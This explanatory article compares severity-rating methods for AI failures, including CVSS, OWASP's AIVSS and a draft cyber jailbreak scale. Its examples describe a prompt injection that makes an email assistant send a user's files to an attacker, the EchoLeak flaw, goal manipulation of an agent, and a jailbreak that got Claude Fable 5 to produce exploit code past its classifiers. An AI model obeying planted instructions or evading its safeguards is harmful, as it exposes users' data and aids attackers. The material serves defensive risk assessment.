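# Rating the severity of AI safety failures: methods from cybersecurity, risk management, safety engineering, public health and catastrophe planning

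## What a severity rating measures

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad the consequences of a failure are or would be, usually given as a word or a number on a fixed scale. Security teams have long rated flaws in software, safety engineers have rated faults in aircraft and cars, and health agencies have rated drug errors. Developers, regulators and researchers now apply the same methods to generative AI, systems that produce text, images, code or actions in response to a prompt. Most of these methods were developed before generative AI, and they often fit it poorly.

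People rate failures to decide what to fix first, whom to tell and how fast to act. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize software repairs by risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws and must also check for signs of an intruder, while some low-risk bugs can wait until a system's next major upgrade. Under such a rule, rating a flaw too high wastes scarce engineering time, and rating it too low leaves systems open to attack for months.

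Ratings can also determine legal reporting deadlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines in the EU's AI Act: two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Infrastructure disruption has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because early warning can still limit a failure that is spreading through a power grid. Urgency can therefore differ from severity, although one rating often has to cover both. Companies also use severity levels to route alerts to the right team, but Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification across the industry, so one company's "high" may not match another's. Developers also have to choose a severity level when someone reports a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets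 past its safeguards, as in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

### Two invented cases

Two invented cases give every method the same facts to work on.

In the dosing case, a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose in 1 of every 10,000 answers to questions about dosing. It receives 1,000,000 such questions a day, so about 100 of its daily answers are dangerous. Nobody is attacking the chatbot. The case does not specify how many users act on a dangerous answer, but some will read the packet or ask a pharmacist first, so there will be fewer than 100 poisonings a day.

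In the email case, an attacker hides instructions in an email to someone whose AI office assistant reads mail and can open and send files. The assistant follows the instructions and sends the user's files to the attacker. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The case has no failure rate, because the number of thefts depends on how many attackers try.

### Severity, likelihood, exposure, breadth and risk

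The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines severity as the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences, including death, injury, environmental damage and lost money. The dosing case could end in a patient's death whether the chatbot errs once in ten thousand answers or once in ten million.

Likelihood is how probable or how frequent a failure is, and the figure means little without a stated period or number of uses. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to only one question in 10,000 is practically certain to give at least one on a day when it answers a million questions. Exposure is how much people use a system, and so how many chances a failure has to occur. The expected number of dangerous answers is the rate times the exposure, or 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 a day. If use doubles, so does the expected number, even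 if the model stays the same.

"Exposure" has other meanings that cause confusion. CISA uses it for machines reachable from the public internet. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that car-safety engineers can define it either as how often a dangerous situation arises or as the share of operating time a car spends in one. Switching between these two definitions can change the score entirely.

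Breadth is how many people, systems, tasks or models one failure reaches. The dosing chatbot may mislead a hundred different people a day. In the email case, one message takes files from one user, but those files may hold data on thousands of clients, and the same hidden text may work on every copy of the assistant. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) list the scope and geographic scale of a harm as dimensions separate from its severity. They also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

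Risk combines severity and likelihood. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood of the event. The military definition is similar. Usage elsewhere is looser. NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of risk from government publications, and one of them, "the relative impact that an exploited vulnerability would have", leaves out likelihood.

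The difference between severity and risk matters in cybersecurity, where many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's page on the scale, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, makes the same point about the base score in a heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Yet the government page also lists deciding which flaws to repair first as a common use of the scores, and a sensible order depends on likelihood as well as severity. CISA now tells agencies to consider whether attackers already exploit a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them.

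Severity ratings for AI failures sometimes also measure likelihood. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the failures of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, on four criteria: the scope of possible harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether someone could detect the failure before harm occurred. Scope and reversibility describe consequences. Detectability mostly affects how likely the harm is, since a failure caught in time may hurt nobody. The paper presents its ratings only as illustrations. Where the consequences depend heavily on the deployment, it assumes a typical high-stakes one, so the same failure in a low-stakes product could deserve a much lower rating.

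### Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. In the email case, it is the assistant's tendency to obey text in incoming messages, which exists before anyone sends a malicious email. ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the US defence industry, quotes NIST's definition, which covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software.

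A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. A chatbot that sometimes states a dangerous dose is a hazard even on days when every user checks the answer. The term "hazard" comes from safety work, and "vulnerability" comes from security work. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to stop hostile people or conditions from harming the system. The categories overlap because an attack on a system can lead to harm outside it, which is why the vulnerable email assistant is also a hazard to its user.

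An incident is an event in which harm happened. For example, a patient takes the dose that a chatbot recommended and ends up in hospital. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time, the event is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda classify as a hazard. Other definitions, including some in law, separate incidents from hazards differently.

Incident records blur these categories further. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, and an AI agent itself acted in 380 of them. It includes vulnerability disclosures and some security tests alongside real-world events. It lists a disclosure and a later attack separately only when the attack has its own source and raises its own question of whether harm occurred. The number of records therefore does not show how many injuries or thefts took place.

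For a rater, incidents differ from vulnerabilities and hazards mainly in the evidence available. After an incident, someone can count the injured patients or the stolen files. A vulnerability or a hazard may have no victims yet, so the rater has to imagine the consequences and choose whether to rate the worst credible outcome or the usual one. In the dosing case, the worst credible outcome could be a death and the usual one a day of nausea.

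### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels are ranked but the steps between them have no fixed size. "Critical" is worse than "high", but the scale doesn't define how much worse. Krisper, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, argues that such scales support only comparisons of order. Replacing "high risk" and "low severity" with 3 and 1 makes it look reasonable to multiply them, but the numbers are still only labels.

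Krisper uses two oil leaks to show the problem with multiplying scores. A car leaks half a litre every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half year. Size scores 1 for up to 0.1 litre, 2 for up to 1 litre, 3 for up to 10 litres and 4 for anything more. Frequency scores 1 for yearly, 2 for monthly, 3 for weekly and 4 for daily. The car's leak scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane's scores 4 × 1 = 4, so the car's looks worse. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year, nearly eight times the car's 26 (Krisper gives about 100 for the car, an arithmetical error).

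The numbering is arbitrary too. Other sets of numbers keep the four levels in the same order and give different results:

| Numbers for the four levels | Car | Plane | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | Car |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Plane |

The leaks are the same in every row, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

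Broad levels also hide differences within them. In an example about a language model's biased outputs, Khlaaf rates the likelihood as "occasional", a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If that is a rate per answer, and the model gives a million answers a day, "occasional" could mean anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 biased answers a day.

Krisper recommends replacing ordinal ranks with estimates of real quantities, using ranges and probabilities to express uncertainty. This is practical in the dosing case, where the error rate and the number of questions are known. It is harder in the email case. An analyst could put a range on the number of future attacks, but it might be too wide to be much help. A rough rank takes only minutes and hardly any data to assign, and it is still useful there for sorting, as long as nobody does arithmetic with it.

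### What makes generative AI awkward to rate

Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so a question that got a safe answer once may get a dangerous one the next time. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers to one dosing question in 10,000, and errors are independent, a tester who asks 100 dosing questions has about a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. The tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

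If a chatbot gives a bad answer to an average of 1 in 10,000 questions, every question could carry a tiny chance of a bad answer. The chatbot could also be wrong every time about one obscure drug, which comes up once in 10,000 questions. The daily total of bad answers is the same, but in the second case everyone who asks about that drug is in danger, and a tester who knows where to look will find the fault at once. Khlaaf similarly points out that methods from hardware engineering rely on measured rates of random breakdown in parts, whereas software fails systematically, from causes in its design, which a failure rate does little to uncover.

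One model also has many uses. A misplaced decimal point is harmless in a short story and possibly fatal in a prescription, and the developer of a general model may not know which one a customer is writing. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risk properly without a defined operating envelope, which is a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Designers of self-driving cars write such descriptions, specifying for instance the roads and weather a car can handle. Someone rating a general-purpose chatbot has to pick a use first, and that choice determines much of the rating.

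Harm can occur without an attacker, as in the dosing case. A security scale that rates the difficulty of an attack doesn't naturally fit that case, because the patient asked an ordinary question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's cognitive errors, a scheme that works whether or not anyone meant harm.

Finally, retraining seldom removes a flaw cleanly. A programmer can often replace a faulty line of code and send out the fix as a patch. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted together in training, and developers can rarely identify which ones produce a wrong dose. Further training may make the error rarer without removing it for unusually worded questions, and it may introduce errors into answers that used to be right. Developers therefore rely heavily on mitigations, measures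 that make a flaw harder to trigger or less harmful without removing it. A filter could compare each dose with a reference table, or the office assistant could ask its user before sending a file.

Five fields offer ways to rate such failures. Cybersecurity specialists score weaknesses that attackers can use and, more recently, what a jailbreak gives an attacker. Risk managers consider a failure's likelihood as well as its impact on an organisation and the people affected. Safety engineers look for hazards across a whole system, whether or not an attacker is involved. Public health agencies have scales for outbreaks, drug errors and product recalls, and catastrophe planners set thresholds for rare and very large harms. The fields differ on whether likelihood counts towards the rating, how to measure the breadth of harm, and what happens to a rating when no patch exists.

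## Treating AI flaws as software vulnerabilities: CVSS and AIVSS

An AI office assistant is software that runs on ordinary servers and connects to ordinary mailboxes, and many security specialists want to rate its flaws on CVSS, the scale they already use for other software. Their main argument is that a separate AI scale would make it harder to decide which flaws to fix first. A large organisation's security team may have thousands of unrepaired flaws, which it sorts with tools that read CVSS scores. If a prompt injection flaw were scored on a different scale, someone would have to work out by hand whether to deal with it before or after a firewall flaw.

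CVSS also makes a rater's reasoning visible. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to include its vector string, a line of abbreviations that records the choices behind the score. A critic can then dispute one choice instead of the whole score. Prompt injection suits CVSS better than many AI failures do because it involves an attacker, a way in and something to steal.

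### The base metrics, applied to the email case

CVSS 4.0 has four groups of metrics. The base metrics describe the flaw itself, using a reasonable worst case across the places where the software runs. The threat metrics adjust the score for current attacks, and the environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's circumstances. The supplemental metrics add information without changing the score. A product's maker usually supplies the base metrics, and its customers supply the threat and environmental ones.

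There are eleven base metrics. The table combines the last three, which repeat the same losses for other systems.

| Base metric | What the rater decides | Email case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Whether the attacker can strike over the internet, from a nearby network, through local access, or only by touching the machine | Network |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker must get past a built-in defence | Low |
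| Attack Requirements | Whether success depends on conditions in the target's deployment, such as timing | None |
| Privileges Required | What level of account the attacker needs beforehand | None |
| User Interaction | Whether anyone other than the attacker must take part | None |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks from the flawed system | High |
| Integrity | How much of the system's data the attacker can alter | None |
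| Availability | How far the attacker can put the system out of action | None |
| The same three losses in other systems | How far the damage spreads | None for all three |

Some of these choices are easy. Anyone on the internet can send an email, and the attacker needs no account at the victim's company. The files leak but stay intact and usable. FIRST allows a High confidentiality rating even when an attacker gets only some of the protected information, if disclosing it does direct and serious damage.

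Other choices depend on details that the case leaves out. If the assistant has a filter for hidden instructions and the attacker must disguise the text to get past it, Attack Complexity becomes High. Time spent finding a wording that works doesn't raise the rating, because FIRST tells raters to assume that the attacker already knows the system well, and to ignore time and the number of attempts when rating this metric.

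A need for repeated attempts can count under Attack Requirements. FIRST's example is a race condition, where an attacker has to act within a brief window and may need several tries. A language model that obeys hidden text one time in five would also take several tries to exploit, but the cause is the model's own randomness rather than a condition of the deployment, so a rater could defend either None or Present.

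User Interaction is None if the assistant reads every message as it arrives. It is Passive if the assistant reads mail only when the user asks for a summary, because the user unknowingly sets off the attack with an ordinary request. It is Active if the user must accept a warning before the files go out.

The rater also has to decide where the flawed system ends. FIRST treats a component that serves only one product, such as a database that only a smart speaker uses, as part of that product. The table treats the assistant and the user's files as one office product. But the stolen files may be in a store that many other programs use. In that case, a strict rater could record the theft as a loss from another system and move the High rating to a different row.

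### From eleven choices to one number

The choices in the table can be written as a vector string, which begins AV:N/AC:L (Attack Vector Network, Attack Complexity Low) and continues in the same way through all eleven metrics. CVSS 4.0 converts the string to a number mainly by looking it up. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups of similar severity, using coarse levels for five properties: how easily an attacker can reach the flaw (three levels), how hard the attack is (two), the damage to the flawed system weighed by its importance to the organisation (five), the damage to other systems (three) and how far attackers have got in using the flaw (three). Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270.

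Experts then compared sample combinations from the groups, and FIRST used their answers to put the groups in order. The experts also chose where in that order each severity band begins, to match the bands of the previous version: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. A published table lists a top score for each group. A combination milder than the worst in its group loses a little from that score, in proportion to how much milder it is.

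The email case falls in a group with a top score of 8.8. It loses just under 0.1 because the attack does not affect integrity or availability, so the final score is 8.7, High. If the user has to ask for a summary first, the case drops to a lower group and scores 7.1. The 1.6-point difference comes from how the product fetches mail, although the thief gets the same files in both cases.

This method avoids some of the problems Krisper found with multiplying ranks, because people ordered the groups by comparing whole cases. The decimals still look more exact than an expert ranking can justify. *CVSS v4*, an implementation by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, omits the decimals and returns only the severity band.

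### Threat, environment and safety

The threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept (someone has published a working demonstration) and Unreported. When the rater has no information, the score is calculated as if the value were Attacked, so threat information can lower a score but never raise it. This metric is the main way likelihood affects a CVSS score.

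The environmental metrics let a customer replace any base value with one that fits its own set-up. For example, a company that has stopped its assistant from sending files outside the company could lower the value for confidentiality loss. Customers can also mark confidentiality, integrity or availability as more or less important for their system.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that customers use both groups. However, the National Vulnerability Database assesses only the base metrics, so its scores describe a worst case that is not specific to any organisation.

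The supplemental metrics cover things like how hard it is to recover and how much effort a response takes. One of them, Automatable, records whether an attacker can automate the whole attack against many targets. The attacker in the email case probably can, because the same message can go to thousands of people, but the score is 8.7 whether or not the attack can be automated.

Safety appears in two of the groups. As a supplemental metric, it lets a manufacturer warn that a flaw could injure someone, again without affecting the score. As an environmental metric, it does affect the score. A customer who can foresee injuries can record a Safety impact, which puts the flaw at the highest level for damage to other systems, a level that base metrics alone cannot reach. The injury must be at least "marginal", which IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines as a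 major injury to one or more people. Anything at or above that threshold gets the same value, whether one person breaks their spine or an explosion kills fifty people.

### EchoLeak

The email case closely resembles EchoLeak, a real flaw that researchers at Aim Security demonstrated in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak its user's data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft scored it 9.3 (Critical) on the previous version of CVSS.

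Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, had also used the older scale to rate prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. They scored it 5.9 (Medium), assuming that the attack is difficult, needs a user's help and leaks little information. But they were rating a technique from a research paper, while Microsoft was rating a demonstrated attack on a product that handles companies' internal documents. The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can reach, so a score for the technique is a poor guide to its severity in any particular product.

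### Why the dosing case barely fits

FIRST defines the impact metrics as the effects of a successfully exploited vulnerability, but the dosing chatbot has no attacker. A wrong dose might count as a loss of integrity, which FIRST describes as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. However, the same definition requires an attacker to modify data without permission, and nobody has done so here. A rater who counted the wrong dose anyway could still calculate a score. Users reach the chatbot over the internet without special privileges and have no defences to get past, so a Low integrity loss with no other damage would score 6.9, Medium.

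The score would stay at 6.9 even if a patient died. Only a customer, such as a hospital, could account for the death by setting the environmental Safety value, and a member of the public who asks the chatbot about a dose has no security team to do that. The number of people affected doesn't change the score either, so the chatbot would score the same whether it gave a hundred dangerous answers a day or one a year. FIRST lists both the number of customers affected and threats to life as outside the scope of CVSS, although the Safety value partly covers threats to life.

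A defender of CVSS could argue, probably rightly, that the dosing error isn't a vulnerability and belongs on a different scale. But that weakens the argument for a single list. The hospital would still have to decide whether to fix the dosing error or the email flaw first, and CVSS could properly rate only the email flaw.

### AIVSS: adding the agent to the score

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common web security flaws, has built the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a scale for AI agents, on top of CVSS. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026. OWASP argues that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more damaging. Its example is SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a program's input. The attack is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but it could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email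 them to a competitor.

An AIVSS rater starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The ratings for the email case are partly guesses, because the case doesn't describe the assistant's memory or its logs.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Email case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers | 0.5 |
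| Language | Plain-language prompts that directly drive actions | 1 |
| Context | Decisions based on broad signals from the surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | No way to trace why the agent acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 |
| Identity | Taking on different roles or crossing between customers' accounts | 0 |
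| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own tools or control flow, or writing and running code | 0 |

The total, 4.5, goes into the first of two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, because a published prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

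For the email case, the uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 0.57. With no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 9.3, which moves the flaw from High to Critical. The guesses have little effect on this score, which would be 9.0 if all five half points became zeros and 9.6 if they all became full points.

The factors raise the scores of minor flaws much more, because the formula adds a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors total 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, for a final score of 7.1 (High). OWASP presents this as a case where the agent's abilities cause most of the risk, and recommends restricting the agent over patching the flaw.

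However, the CVSS score of 2.1 rests on a misreading of the standard. OWASP rates User Interaction as Active because the attacker must hold a conversation with the assistant. FIRST's metric covers only people other than the attacker, so the value should be None. With that change, the CVSS score rises to 6.3 and the AIVSS score to 8.6. The flaw is therefore not minor even before the agent's abilities are counted, and those abilities add 2.3 points instead of 5.

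The formula also pushes scores together at the top of the scale. OWASP gives three of its ten examples a factor total of 7.5. In an agent with that total, a flaw with a CVSS score of just 0.1 and no mitigations would get an AIVSS score of 7.3, which is High. The ten examples cover every CVSS band from Low to Critical, but on AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells raters to treat different scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with all ten flaws would have to rank seven of them equally as its top priority.

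Mitigation can lower the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor for the risk, because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total. With strong defences, the factor is 0.67 and the email case falls to 6.2, well below its CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP says that the designers agreed on the 0.67 among themselves, and that it plans to adjust the value as organisations report results.

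AIVSS starts from the CVSS base score, so harm left out of that score can be missing from the AIVSS score too. In one OWASP example, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water and begins an automated decontamination. OWASP records no damage outside the plant's own system and doesn't use the Safety value, so the CVSS score is only 6.9. The AIVSS uplift for the agent's autonomy and powerful tools raises the score to 9.2, but neither score reflects the city's loss of water.

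### What changed between versions 0.5 and 0.8

In version 0.5, OWASP added up the ten factors to get a separate score out of 10, averaged it with the CVSS score and multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. Averaging could make a serious flaw look moderate. In one example, a compromised software library gave an attacker complete control of the host computer. The attack scored 9.3 on CVSS but only 1.0 on the agent factors, because it hardly depended on the agent's abilities, and its final score was 5.0 (Medium). In version 0.8, the same attack scores 9.7.

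The new version adds the mitigation factor and cuts the multiplier for flaws with no known exploit from 0.91 to 0.5. It also replaces goal-driven planning, one of the ten factors, with reliance on natural language. All ten example scores went up, and the number of Critical ratings rose from zero to seven.

The new formula accounts for only part of the rise. The assistant with shifting goals went from 3.0 to 7.1. Its old factor total of 4.0 would score 5.2 under the new formula, so the remaining 1.9 points come from changes in the factor ratings. OWASP had rated the assistant 0 for memory, opacity and self-modification, and now rates it 1 for each, although the scenario is almost the same. Anyone comparing an agent's scores across the two versions could easily mistake these changes for a change in the agent.

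### An early test on 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether existing scales can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to copy a model, and rated all 56 on four systems: the older version of CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. DREAD averages marks out of ten for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The OWASP Risk Rating, which is separate from AIVSS, combines 15 marks, including ones for reputational damage and loss of privacy. SSVC is a decision tree that leads to a recommendation on how soon to act.

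They concluded that scores varied very little between attacks and that many of the factors, especially those with fixed sets of values as in CVSS, suit these attacks poorly. For CVSS and SSVC they measured variation with entropy, which is zero when every attack gets the same value and one bit when attacks split evenly between two values. The table shows the entropy of the CVSS ratings they published for 24 of the attacks: eight jailbreaks that need no access to the model's inner workings, eight prompt injections, and eight evasion attacks, which alter a text slightly so that a model misclassifies it.

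| CVSS 3 metric | Values given to the 24 attacks | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network 24 | 0 |
| Attack Complexity | Low 15, High 9 | 0.95 |
| Privileges Required | None 23, Low 1 | 0.25 |
| User Interaction | None 20, Required 4 | 0.65 |
| Scope (whether damage spreads to other systems) | Unchanged 19, Changed 5 | 0.74 |
| Confidentiality | Low 15, None 9 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | High 19, None 3, Low 2 | 0.94 |
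| Availability | None 24 | 0 |

Two of the eight metrics never vary and a third hardly does, but the other five distinguish between attacks. The final scores are also more spread out than the conclusion suggests. The eight prompt injections range from 5.9 to 9.3, with five rated Medium, two High and one Critical. SSVC separated them less, giving seven of the eight its most urgent recommendation. The jailbreak scores should be more spread out than published, because three of them don't match their vectors. Two attacks listed at 7.2 should score 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should score 3.7.

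The study's main weakness is that language models rated the attacks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI each scored every attack, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the scores. Averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle, which reduces variation whatever the scale. GPT-4o also gave two attacks identical scores on the OWASP Risk Rating and changed them only when the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, so some of the variation came from that request. Until a human corrected it, Llama made the same mistake as OWASP, counting the attacker's own typing as user interaction.

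To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models rate nine software flaws that experts had already scored. They describe the results as closely aligned. The models matched all the experts' choices for seven of the nine flaws on CVSS, but for only one on SSVC. The flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, and their CVSS ratings had been on public websites for years, so the models may have reproduced ratings from their training data. The SSVC result is more worrying because new attacks have no published ratings for the models to reproduce.

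Even with perfect raters, low variation wouldn't prove that a metric is unfit. All 24 attacks correctly got Network for Attack Vector, because an attacker can carry them out remotely. The metric can't help rank these attacks against each other, but it does help rank them against a flaw that requires someone to break into a server room, and security teams want AI flaws scored on CVSS so they can make that kind of comparison. To show that the scale fails, a study would need an independent measure of harm and examples of attacks that differ in harm but get the same score.

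Jailbreaks are the most likely place to find flaws that differ in severity but have the same CVSS vector. Suppose one jailbreak gets a chatbot to swear and another gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. In both cases the attacker types a prompt over the internet, and the chatbot loses no files and keeps running. The two could have identical CVSS vectors, because the difference between them is what the attacker can do afterwards.

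## Rating jailbreaks by what they give an attacker

A rater can distinguish the swearing jailbreak from the nerve-agent one by considering what each lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. Security researchers call this capability gain, or uplift. Anthropic drafted a rating scale based on it in the summer of 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5. The two sides had no shared way to describe how serious the jailbreak was, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

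### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only clearly safe ones would get through. Anthropic calls this range of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin.

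Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* cites a person close to the White House who told Semafor that Amazon had reported the jailbreak to the government.

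At about 5:30 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the White House sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

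Anthropic called the jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that the government had offered only verbal evidence. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a credible partner trusted by both sides had found it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* adds that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, though the basis for this was unclear. According to the same article, an official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level of Mythos.

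Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government and testing other models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor because it unlocked behaviour within the safety margin but not the dangerous abilities beyond it. The company has two other categories: narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range.

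Part of the disagreement arose because Anthropic compared the output in Amazon's report with the output of other models, while the official compared the models themselves. On the official's comparison, any way around Fable 5's safeguards is worrying because the underlying model has Mythos-level ability. Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a hostile group with more time could get from the same technique. However, Anthropic also states that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

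Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (None, or Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so rating a jailbreak that helps someone make nerve agents would require a different scale.

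Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real-world problem. A CJS level therefore combines severity and likelihood.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
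| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works for many targets, tasks or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential |

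The capability gain axis concerns expertise in hacking, while the ease of weaponization axis concerns expertise in handling language models. A technique that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces an exploit as good as a top specialist's would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to find those two.

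The rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ranks applies here, but Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit partly answers it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. If every point stood for a tenfold increase in danger, a jailbreak with two extra points would be a hundred times as dangerous, whichever axes the points came from. Adding the scores therefore works only if a point multiplies the danger by the same amount on every axis. It is hard to see why publishing a technique should multiply the danger by as much as moving from novice-level to expert-level help.

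If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, raters stop scoring and assign it CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still get a higher rating, because points for being famous, broad and easy to use are added together. If raters multiplied real quantities instead, a capability gain of zero would make the result zero without a special rule.

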